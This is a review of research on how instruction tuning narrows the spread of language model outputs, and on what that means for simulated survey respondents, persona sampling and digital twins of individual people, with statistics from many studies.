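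Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared when the entropy of people's answers reached about 0.8 of the maximum, which for a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 76/24. On more divided questions, tuning made predictions worse. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942. That figure overstates how predictable the effect is for a single question, because the researchers grouped the questions by entropy and averaged within each group.

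They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect comes from the tuned models' lower entropy. The lower entropy subtracted 1.74 points on average, while everything else that tuning changed added 6.46, probably through better understanding of the task. On these estimates, tuning adds nearly 5 points overall, despite the harm from reduced spread.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. They chose the second method because it gave tuned models better results, so that advantage may account for part of the 6.46 points. The test is also weak evidence of how much variety a researcher would get by sampling a tuned model repeatedly, since a model can describe a distribution well without being able to sample from it.

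Base models may also do well on divided questions just because they predict near-even splits whatever the question. Imagine a base model that always predicts 50/50 and a tuned model that always predicts 80/20 in favour of the correct majority. If people split 90/10, the tuned model's TV is 0.10 and the base model's is 0.40. If they split 55/45, the figures are 0.25 and 0.05. Tuning seems to help when people agree and hurt when they disagree, even though neither model adjusts the size of its split to how divided people are. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that real base models do tend towards even splits on multiple-choice census questions, so this probably explains part of the pattern.

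A different benchmark, from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), showed no general harm from tuning. Its questions covered facts such as how common diabetes is among Americans of a given age and income. Base and tuned models were both scored using the probabilities they assigned to answer letters. Over 94 tasks, the tuned model did at least as well as its base in every family, though all the models did badly. Scores can't fall below zero, so a useless model and a much worse one get the same score. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that tuning generally destroys knowledge of how populations vary.

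### What to blame on the method and what on the data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, doubt that SFT narrows a model because of its examples, or that more varied examples would help. They argue that the base model already strongly favours some answers, and that SFT reveals and amplifies these preferences. In versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, answers to open-ended prompts were already very similar after SFT, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

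In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The fine-tuned model still had clear favourite images for most topics, such as time as a river, which it can't have copied from those 30 metaphors. Next they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image made up 48% to 92% of later answers, compared with only 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most popular image. The model didn't pick up odd food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

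Fine-tuning data can introduce convergence as well as amplify it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify it, but in their own follow-up, five to seven copies of the food metaphor for time were enough to teach it. When two teacher models write millions of examples, their habits recur far more often than that.

Fortier and colleagues found that base models also converged without any fine-tuning. Given a plain prompt for a metaphor about time, the Llama base model produced varied images. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its answers were about a river. The model may have a latent tendency toward mode collapse, but it could equally be imitating accurately. The cheerful opening suggests that an AI assistant is writing, and assistants vary much less than writers in general. People might often choose a river too, but the study had no human metaphors for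 comparison.

The case for blaming the training data is still strongest for SFT. Likelihood training is designed to reproduce whatever spread its examples have, and the Olmo 3 lineages gained or lost diversity depending on the examples. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, also supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues report that it predicted people better than its base model did and kept the base model's ability to capture divided opinion. Centaur was trained with SFT, the same general method that narrowed the Think models. However, its overall score was only about half that of the ordinary tuned Llama, so preserving spread was not enough to make it the better predictor.

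In preference training, more of the loss comes from the method itself, because its objective can turn a small difference in reward into near unanimity. *Beyond Surface Alignment* examined a separate set of open checkpoints and found that DPO and a standard form of RLHF reduced the branching factor by similar amounts after SFT, which suggests that the choice between them matters little. But repeated rounds of DPO preserved some of the breadth, and the Olmo 3 results show that the size of the loss depends heavily on how much spread remains after SFT.

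Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data determines how quickly a model narrows but not how narrow it ends up, because Think and Instruct finished with similar diversity. Two lineages are weak evidence, particularly when one descends from the other. None of these studies ran a cleaner test, which would train copies of one base model on the same prompts and vary only how many people or models wrote the answers.

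## Simulated survey populations compared with real ones

A silicon sample pools the answers of many personas, usually one answer from each. If every persona answered like a randomly chosen person who fits its description, the pool would have the right spread. But a tuned model often gives the same answer every time it plays a given persona. The pool's spread then depends almost entirely on how much answers differ between personas.

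### Early findings

Soon after Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon samples, other researchers reported that tuned models represented the public poorly. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Jang and colleagues summarise the result as a skew towards the views of particular groups, and Suchecki and Florès note that some models trained on human feedback leaned left.

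Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The average answers could resemble the real ones, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) recount in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, but the simulated answers varied less. Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions to estimate how respondents' characteristics relate to their opinions. With simulated answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those for real answers, and 32% of these (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave a different distribution of answers three months later, because the underlying model had changed.

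Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found much less variance between simulated subpopulations than in real data, along with errors whose direction changed unpredictably from topic to topic. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that persona prompts flatten differences of opinion within a group. Together, these results suggest that variance shrinks both between and within groups. Newer studies confirm the loss within groups but often find that differences between personas grow.

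### How often a persona repeats itself

Jang and colleagues measured how much a single persona's answers vary. They gave GPT-4o questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with five-point answer scales, and described every persona by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They then put 20 questions to five personas, asking each persona every question 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 57% of these 100 persona–question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. In 80%, the persona gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. A persona that gave its usual answer 95% of the time would have only an 8% chance of giving it 50 times in a row.

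Pooling answers from many personas didn't make them match the real survey results. With 100 personas on each of 100 questions, the average total variation distance (TV) between the simulated answers and Pew's results was 0.46. Sampling error in 100 answers would account for no more than about 0.08. When Jang and colleagues built the personas from people who had actually answered each question, the average TV was 0.48, which was not significantly different. A poor match between personas and respondents therefore doesn't explain the error.

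### How a persona over-determines its answer

Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in GPT-5-mini as in Gemini. They call it over-determination, meaning that a persona determines the model's answer far more strongly than the same attributes determine a real person's. The table compares the two models, with the human variance set to 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
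| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The persona explains more of the variance in each model's answers than in people's, and random error in people's answers doesn't account for the gap. Even if half of the human variance were error, the persona would explain about 38% of the rest, compared with about 70% for each model.

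A simulated sample can have this fault and still have the right total variance. Suppose two groups of equal size rate their trust in the courts from 0 to 10.

| | People | Simulated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 4 and 6 | 3 and 7 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 2 | 1 |
| Variance between groups | 1 | 4 |
| Variance within groups | 4 | 1 |
| Total variance | 5 | 5 |
| Group difference in within-group standard deviations | 1 | 4 |

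The overall average is also right, at 5. But if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the less trusting group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group 24% of the time among real people and only 0.2% of the time in the simulated sample. Anyone who planned a survey from the simulated data would recruit about a sixteenth of the people needed to detect the real difference, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the figure in the last row.

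Giving each persona its group's most common answer removes variation within groups, but it can either widen or narrow the differences between them. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, a model that always gives the most common answer produces 100% and 0%, so a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If the true figures are 80% and 60%, the model answers yes for everyone and the gap disappears. The effect depends on whether the most common answer differs between groups, which may be why Boelaert and colleagues found too little variance between groups while Suchecki and Florès found too much.

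The models' answers followed typical answers more closely than real people's did. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of people with each profile, then correlated it with individual answers. The correlation was 0.44 for real people (the square root of 0.192), 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini.

Li and colleagues suggest that training for accuracy makes a model's answers homogeneous. Suppose a share pᵢ of people hold opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches a random person's is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This is at most the largest pᵢ, which the model reaches by always giving the most common opinion. Always picking the most popular move likewise scores best on the chess test of human likeness. The argument doesn't fit imitation training, whose loss is lowest when each qᵢ equals pᵢ, but it does fit post-training that rewards one correct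 answer.

Simulated answers also depend on different persona attributes from those that predict real answers. Suchecki and Florès calculated each attribute's share of the explained variance by adding the attributes in many different orders and averaging how much each one contributed.

| Share of the explained variance | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
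| Personal circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models relied most on values whose wording resembled the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, views on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but 14% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. Removing the three most influential attributes for each question eliminated about half of the variation due to the persona.

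Because a few values drive many of the models' answers, their answers to different questions are also more correlated than people's. People's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, and the models' along about five. Some of the models' reliance on values may come from the prompt, which always listed them just before the question.

### Recovering averages and rankings

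Simulated samples do better when researchers only need to know which questions get high or low answers. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built 1,271 personas from people who took the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that the 2025 survey had not asked. The team registered its predictions in July 2026, before 1,161 residents took the new survey, so the model could not have memorised the results.

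The rank correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Two statistical predictions from the 2025 data reached only about 0.2. The median error in an average was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team excluded the ten questions that had appeared in the 2024 survey, so memory of old results can't explain the success.

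The model was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people. The rank correlation between simulated and real variances was 0.31, below the registered threshold, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the real respondents. Simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people, and varied less than people's on 16 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the personas said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents. Bafna and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which probably removed some variation. However, fine-tuning copies of the model on the answers of 85 past respondents raised the average variance to 0.09, so the temperature wasn't the main cause.

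The model again overestimated how much people knew. It predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the true figure was 56%.

A model can rank questions correctly by their average answer and still get the averages wrong. Suchecki and Florès found that the average simulated answer differed from the human average by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Both models' personas were more interested in politics than real people, more willing to take responsibility for climate change and less religious. The models may be giving socially desirable answers, which could also explain why the best models in Hu and colleagues' benchmark often predicted answers about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies less accurately than an even split across the options would.

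*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which estimates how many real respondents a simulator can replace, reports Zerhoudi's (2026) finding that models' shared errors can cancel in a comparison of two groups when they affect both equally. Such results support the more optimistic view of Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies.

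But these successes may not require a language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models reproduced the direction of relationships between answers, but simple statistical methods matched or beat them. Those methods do need some human data.

### Differences between groups

The Baltimore study also shows how understated variation can make group differences look larger. Bafna and colleagues predicted the difference between pairs of groups on each question and expressed it in the sample's own standard deviations. The table gives the average absolute difference over 21 questions. The last two columns use the published variances to convert these differences to points on a 100-point answer scale, so their values are approximate.

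| | Simulated, in standard deviations | Real, in standard deviations | Simulated, in points | Real, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.45 | 0.29 | 11 | 9 |
| Black and White residents | 0.41 | 0.31 | 10 | 9 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.72 | 0.32 | 18 | 10 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.13 | 0.15 | 3 | 5 |

The simulated racial difference is a third too large in standard deviations but nearly right in points. Most of the excess comes from dividing by a standard deviation that is too small. The employment difference is much too large by either measure. Only 51 unemployed people took part, but sampling error would tend to inflate the real average, so it can't explain the gap.

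Simulated groups differed in the right direction on 86% of questions for place and race and 71% for employment, but on only 52% for ideology, which is no better than chance. Real conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions, so there was little to predict. Party differences are often larger on national Pew questions, but with Jang and colleagues' ordinary persona prompts, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans still had the right direction on only 64% of 50 questions.

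*Plausible but Not Valid* offers more favourable evidence. Changing only a persona's job role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, and changing only its education moved them by 0.33. These shifts were similar in size and direction to the differences between real groups. Because they were measured in human standard deviations, a narrow spread in the simulated answers could not inflate them.

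Models can also produce false differences between groups. Neumann and colleagues asked nine models to rate how harmful various claims were from the point of view of a man, a woman or an average person. Some claims were harmless and either obviously true or obviously false, such as "A circle is round." Men and women should agree about these, but seven of the models gave significantly different average ratings when answering as a man and as a woman. For GPT-5-mini the difference was only 0.11 points. When repeated answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference in wording between two prompts can produce a statistically significant gap.

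The average person's rating often fell outside the range between the men's and women's averages, although it should lie within it because the population is a mixture of both. Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt. Only 12 gave results compatible with a model that places the average person's rating within that range on at least 80% of claims.

Language models reverse some real differences. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 11 open models in four factorial survey experiments, in which respondents rate short descriptions of fictional people. The attributes in the descriptions vary systematically, so a regression can estimate the effect of each one. About 500 people took part in each experiment, each rating up to eight descriptions. The models rated every description many times, without personas.

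In one experiment, respondents acted as landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. The six tuned models rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher. In an experiment about fair wages, effects were smaller in every model than in people. However, one tuned model gave job applicants an extra 0.79 points for a college degree, more than people did.

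Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers the socially desirable answers that models learn in post-training. As support, they report that the same models still gave stereotyped answers on a separate test. Their main results concern average effects rather than spread, but they show that the differences a model produces between groups aren't simply exaggerations of real ones.

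Models also predict answers less accurately for a specific group than for a general population. Hu and colleagues tested leading models of the time on both, using groups such as people aged 30 to 49. Scores were 1.3 to 4.6 points lower out of 100 for specific groups, depending on the model. The loss averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for gender. The best overall score was 40.8, so a loss of 9.9 is large. The team chose questions on which groups differed most, so the loss would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

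### How much of the total spread survives

Published estimates of how much simulated answers vary in total range from almost none to nearly all of the human amount. At the low end, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated samples with World Values Survey data from Singapore. The simulated answers varied less than people's on every question and did not vary at all on eight. At the high end, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) used Mandarin-language survey data. The table converts these and other results to variance ratios, where 1 means the same variance as people's answers.

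| | Simulated variance as a share of human variance |
|---|---|
| *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* | about 0.06 |
| Bafna and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | about 0.6 |
| Suchecki and Florès, GPT-5-mini | 0.62 |
| *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* | 0.84–0.85 |
| Suchecki and Florès, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 |

The studies differ in models, questions and personas, so the table can't show what makes the ratio high or low. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* also tested a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The random forest's ratio was 0.72, lower than the language models'. The loss of variance isn't unique to language models, because any method that outputs its best guess for each person tends to lose variance.

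Another benchmark covers more kinds of statistical pattern. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues tested 15 models against seven social science surveys, four of which followed people over time. They found that the models had clear limitations when prompts contained little information about each person. Bafna and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that simulated answers vary too little.

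Averages across questions hide the fact that models vary too little on some questions and too much on others. In Suchecki and Florès's study, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people. Gemini's variance on that question was 0.23 times the human variance, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.13 times. But both models varied more than people did on whether children should learn obedience. The persona-driven part of the variance alone was 1.22 times the total human variance. Overall, Gemini varied more than people did on six of the 15 questions and GPT-5-mini on two.

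Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term persona collapse for a simulated population that is less diverse than its personas should make it. They combined 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies, into 1,144 personas. Eight tuned models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as these personas, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. The effective number of choices, out of 5, was 3.69 for people and between 1.36 and 3.58 for seven of the models. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, varied more than people did, at 4.49.

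Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 brought the simulated answers only slightly closer to covering the range of real respondents. In related work that Suchecki and Florès describe, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how much each real respondent differed from the most similar simulated one. All six models they tested did worse than a method that used the overall human percentages to draw each answer independently, even though that method ignores how a person's answers are related.

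The models also exaggerated differences between personas. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of every personality trait. In the models that followed these levels most closely, high and low personas differed by 7.7 to 13.7 within-group standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between typical human groups, but those groups aren't selected for their personalities. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4.1 within-group standard deviations. By that standard, the differences between personas were roughly two to three times too large.

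The results depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role-play, chose the middle option for 84% of personality items but used the widest range of answers on a set of moral scenarios. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral answers, so personas do not always over-determine a model's answers. The study had no human answers to the moral scenarios for comparison, and it included no base models or leading commercial models.

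Base models avoid some of this narrowing, but their answers can be too evenly spread, as on the census questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that a classifier could distinguish whole questionnaires filled in by any of the models, base or tuned, from real ones with very high accuracy, even after they corrected for the order of the options. Weeber and colleagues found that base models were much more likely than tuned ones to give unusable answers, such as listing several options.

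## Models of single individuals

A short persona leaves out most of what makes one person answer differently from another, so a model given only someone's age, job and values can do little more than give a typical answer. Studies of digital twins test whether giving a model more data about a person restores the missing variation.

### Interviews, surveys and retests

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. They repeated both two weeks later. A model then answered as each person, using what they had said but without seeing their answers to the questions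 it had to predict.

The first version of the study reported that the agents reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. A later revision used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and also measured spread.

| Source of the prediction | Same GSS answer as the person | Standard deviation, people = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0 |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.70 |
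| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

The demographic twins had 70% of the human standard deviation but were barely more accurate than predicting the same answer for everyone, so most of their variation did not match real differences between people. Rich data improved both the spread and the accuracy. It also made the twins' answers to one question less predictive of their answers to another, with the average correlation between pairs of questions falling from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 in people.

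This success comes partly from how close the data was to the questions. The team removed near-duplicates, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Newer models don't necessarily vary more. GPT-4o, an older model, lost little variance even when given only demographics.

The other main resource is the public dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, taking 2.42 hours per person on average. The dataset includes 279 personality questions, 85 cognitive questions and a 40-question pricing study (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*). Twins built from these records had an accuracy of about 0.72 on questions held back from them. That is 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when asked the same questions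 again (0.817).

A twin can exceed a person's retest accuracy, which is often treated as a ceiling. Someone who says yes 90% of the time gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a twin that always says yes matches them 90% of the time. The twin scores higher because it leaves out the person's inconsistency.

A high share of retest accuracy also doesn't show that a twin captures anything specific to its person. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the Twin-2K-500 result and compared the twins with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other people's answers. The baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0%. The baseline also beat the models' predictions in three other datasets. By contrast, Park and colleagues' twins built from the richest data were 13.5 points more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, so rich data can help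 on some questions.

### The Columbia mega-study

The broadest test so far used questions that had little to do with the data given to the twins. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on topics including misinformation, hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. People from the Twin-2K-500 panel and their twins took part in the studies. The researchers recorded their planned comparisons in advance (preregistration). Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, with about 128,000 characters of its person's earlier answers in the prompt.

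The studies measured 164 outcomes. Accuracy on each was 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the answer scale.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 |

Hundreds of answers about a person therefore improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no personal data. Like the test of matching moves in chess, this measure favours narrow answers. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.75. Predicting each person's answer by picking another person's at random reproduces the human spread but has an accuracy of 0.67.

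Correlation is a better test of whether the twins capture differences between people. For each of 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with those of their human counterparts. The correlation was positive on 157 outcomes but averaged only 0.197. It was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially desirable.

Full records improved the correlation much more than the accuracy. On a question about lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, twins built from demographics might both answer 3, and twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order.

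The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than people's on 154 outcomes, and the difference was significant on 146 of them. Ahn and colleagues calculated the ratio of the twins' standard deviation to people's for 133 of the questions, using twins at temperature zero. The median ratio was 0.63, equivalent to about 40% of the human variance. The twins' average answers also differed from people's, by a mean of 0.352 human standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that a sample of about ten people would estimate the population average equally well.

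Digital twins matched people in six of the 31 preregistered comparisons, failed to match them in 20 and gave mixed results in five. The comparisons included whether the twins showed a known experimental effect.

Changing the model or the temperature made little difference. The best set-up was GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, with an average correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Ahn and colleagues measure the share of variance in people's deviations from each question's average answer that the twins' deviations explain. The table gives this share for twins with full records.

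| Model | Temperature | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 4.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 | 3.05% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 2.81% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2.19% |

The comparison puts Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because random sampling lowers the correlation with a particular person. GPT-4.1 did worse at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.

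Low spread also appears outside these 19 studies. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 500 Twin-2K-500 twins a ten-question scale of distrust in health care. The twins' standard deviations were 0.27 to 0.76 times those of 400 Philadelphia jurors who took the same scale about two decades earlier. Because the jurors were not the people the twins were modeled on, this comparison can't separate the twins' errors from real differences between the samples.

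### How much a good twin should vary

Whether a ratio of 0.63 is a fault depends on whether a twin's answer is meant to be the best guess at the person's answer or a random draw from the answers the person might give. The derivation below doesn't come from the twin studies, but it uses only the law of total variance.

Let Y be a person's answer and X everything the twin knows about that person. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is m = E[Y | X], the average answer of everyone who fits the record. The variance of Y is the variance of m plus whatever variance remains among people with the same record. That remainder is unrelated to m, so the covariance of Y and m equals the variance of m. Writing σ for a standard deviation and r for the correlation between Y and m,

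r = Var(m) / (σ_Y σ_m) = σ_m / σ_Y, so σ_m = r σ_Y.

Calibrated best guesses therefore have r times the human standard deviation, or a fifth of it if r is 0.2. If a twin's guesses vary more than that, they are more extreme than their accuracy justifies.

Now suppose the twin draws an answer Y′ at random from the distribution of Y given X. Over the whole population, Y′ varies exactly as much as the human answers do. But given X, the draw is independent of the person's real answer, so the covariance of Y and Y′ is still Var(m), or r²σ_Y². Both standard deviations are now σ_Y, so the correlation is r². At r = 0.2, it falls to 0.04.

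| | Standard deviation, people = 1 | Correlation with the person | Average squared error, human variance = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer for everyone | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Best guess, r = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Random draw, r = 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.92 |
| Mega-study twins, temperature zero | 0.63 | 0.23 | about 1.1 |

The squared error in the last row is rough and probably too low, because it combines the median ratio with the average correlation and leaves out the twins' errors in the average answer.

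A twin's answers can have both full spread and the best individual accuracy only if r = 1, when the twin predicts perfectly. Zhang and Ma (2026) saw this conflict in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. When they remapped twins' personality answers to match the human distribution, using some randomness, the correlations with individual people consistently fell. A twin can avoid the conflict by giving a probability for each possible answer. Researchers can use the probability-weighted average as a best guess or sample answers for realistic spread.

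The mega-study twins meet neither standard. Their ratio of 0.63 is too low for a substitute for a sample of people, which should have a ratio of 1, and too high for best guesses, whose ratio should equal the correlation of 0.23. If two twins differ by 10 points, their human counterparts differ by less than 4 on average (10 × 0.23 / 0.63). Moving every twin's answer about two thirds of the way towards the average answer for its question would make the predictions more accurate but reduce their spread even further.

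Peng and colleagues interpret the low spread as a sign that the twins' answers remain too close to those of the underlying model, and they suggest the ratio of standard deviations as a benchmark for progress. This is reasonable for a simulated population, but a twin could pass by adding noise to its answers, and a perfectly calibrated best guess would fail. The distances between answers are stronger evidence for their interpretation. On a scale from 0 to 1, full twins were on average 0.252 away from their human counterparts, 0.175 from a model with no personal data and 0.132 from twins with demographics alone. The personal records changed the answers, but much of the change followed demographic patterns. Park and colleagues' most detailed twins did not have this problem. They agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a model that had no personal data on 64%.

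Those twins also come closer to a consistent level of spread. On questions with ordered answers, their correlation with people was about 0.64, so the ratio of their spread to people's should be 0.64 if they gave best guesses and 1 if they gave random draws. It was 0.87. The comparison is approximate because the correlation is estimated for the continuous opinions assumed to underlie the answers.

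Even a good predictor with limited information makes some errors that look like faults. Zhang and Ma found that twins' predictions were consistently too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. When the errors (prediction minus answer) of a calibrated best guess are plotted against the answers, the slope is r² − 1, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. At r = 0.2, the slope is −0.96. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for political moderates, which could be just because moderates tend to answer closer to the average. They also found that twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people, which is harder to explain this way.

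### What the records leave out

Best guesses of people's answers would vary less than the answers themselves, even with perfect knowledge of each person's stable opinions. In Ahn and colleagues' retest data, 61.2% of the variance around each question's average was stable. Best guesses that captured all of this stable variance would correlate at √0.612 = 0.78 with people's next answers and have 78% of the human standard deviation. Answers drawn at random from those each person might give, based on the same knowledge, would correlate at 0.612 with people's next answers, the same as the correlation between people's own two answers.

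The twins are far below that limit, and the main reason seems to be that the records don't contain the relevant opinions. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method based on decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same records. Unlike the twins, XGBoost also learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 training participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 training participants, but only the accuracy it reached with about 75.

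Ahn and colleagues found a similar limit with a simpler regression. It explained 9.00% of the variance in the mega-study deviations (a correlation of 0.30), compared with the twins' 4.44% (0.21). If 0.30 is near the highest correlation these records allow, a calibrated best guess should have about 30% of the human standard deviation, and a twin that sampled realistically would have a correlation of only 0.09. On this estimate, limited information accounts for most of the gap between the twins' correlation and the 0.78 that perfect knowledge would allow, although a better method might extract more from the records.

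The twins mostly miss people's opinions on particular questions. Ahn and colleagues divided the stable variance in Twin-2K-500 into two parts. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the total variance. The other 54.8 points came from stable opinions on individual questions, such as liking one policy more than most people do and another less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this second part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, which shows that these opinions are not just noise.

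The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on questions about whether the person supported a policy, but 0.4 on the 29 questions outside the policy task. People had a similar amount of stable, question-specific opinion in both sets. The twins may have lacked relevant facts for the second set or failed to use them, and this comparison doesn't show which.

Fine-tuning can increase the spread of a model's answers without improving its knowledge of people's opinions. Peng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, its median ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.63 to 0.93, close to full human spread, but its recovery of question-specific opinion fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. Adding random noise until the ratio reached 0.93 would have reduced recovery to about 2.0 points, so fine-tuning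 did no better than noise by this measure. Fine-tuning also raised the average error in the mean answers from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Park and colleagues had better results when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on interviews and surveys together with other participants' answers to the target questions. The fine-tuned model matched people's GSS answers 75.2% of the time and was less distorted than the Claude twins on all six measures of answer distributions and relationships between questions. The same training with demographics instead of interviews and surveys reached only 62.2%. This training requires that the researcher has already asked some people the target questions.

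### Over-rational twins

Limited information about a person can't explain why a twin is confidently wrong about what people in general would do. Even with no data about the person, a calibrated twin should assign a typical mistake a probability that matches how often people make it, but twins often behave as if nobody does.

Zhang and Ma tested several newer models as twins on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. In one task, the best strategy is simply to bet on the more likely outcome every time. Only 30% of people did this, but all the models' twins did. Another task shows people a number before asking how many African countries there are, to test whether the number pulls their guesses towards it. The twins hardly reacted to the number, and in three of the models at least 92.95% of them gave the correct answer, 54. People typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own about 45% of the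 time, but in the five models with reported rates, only between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it.

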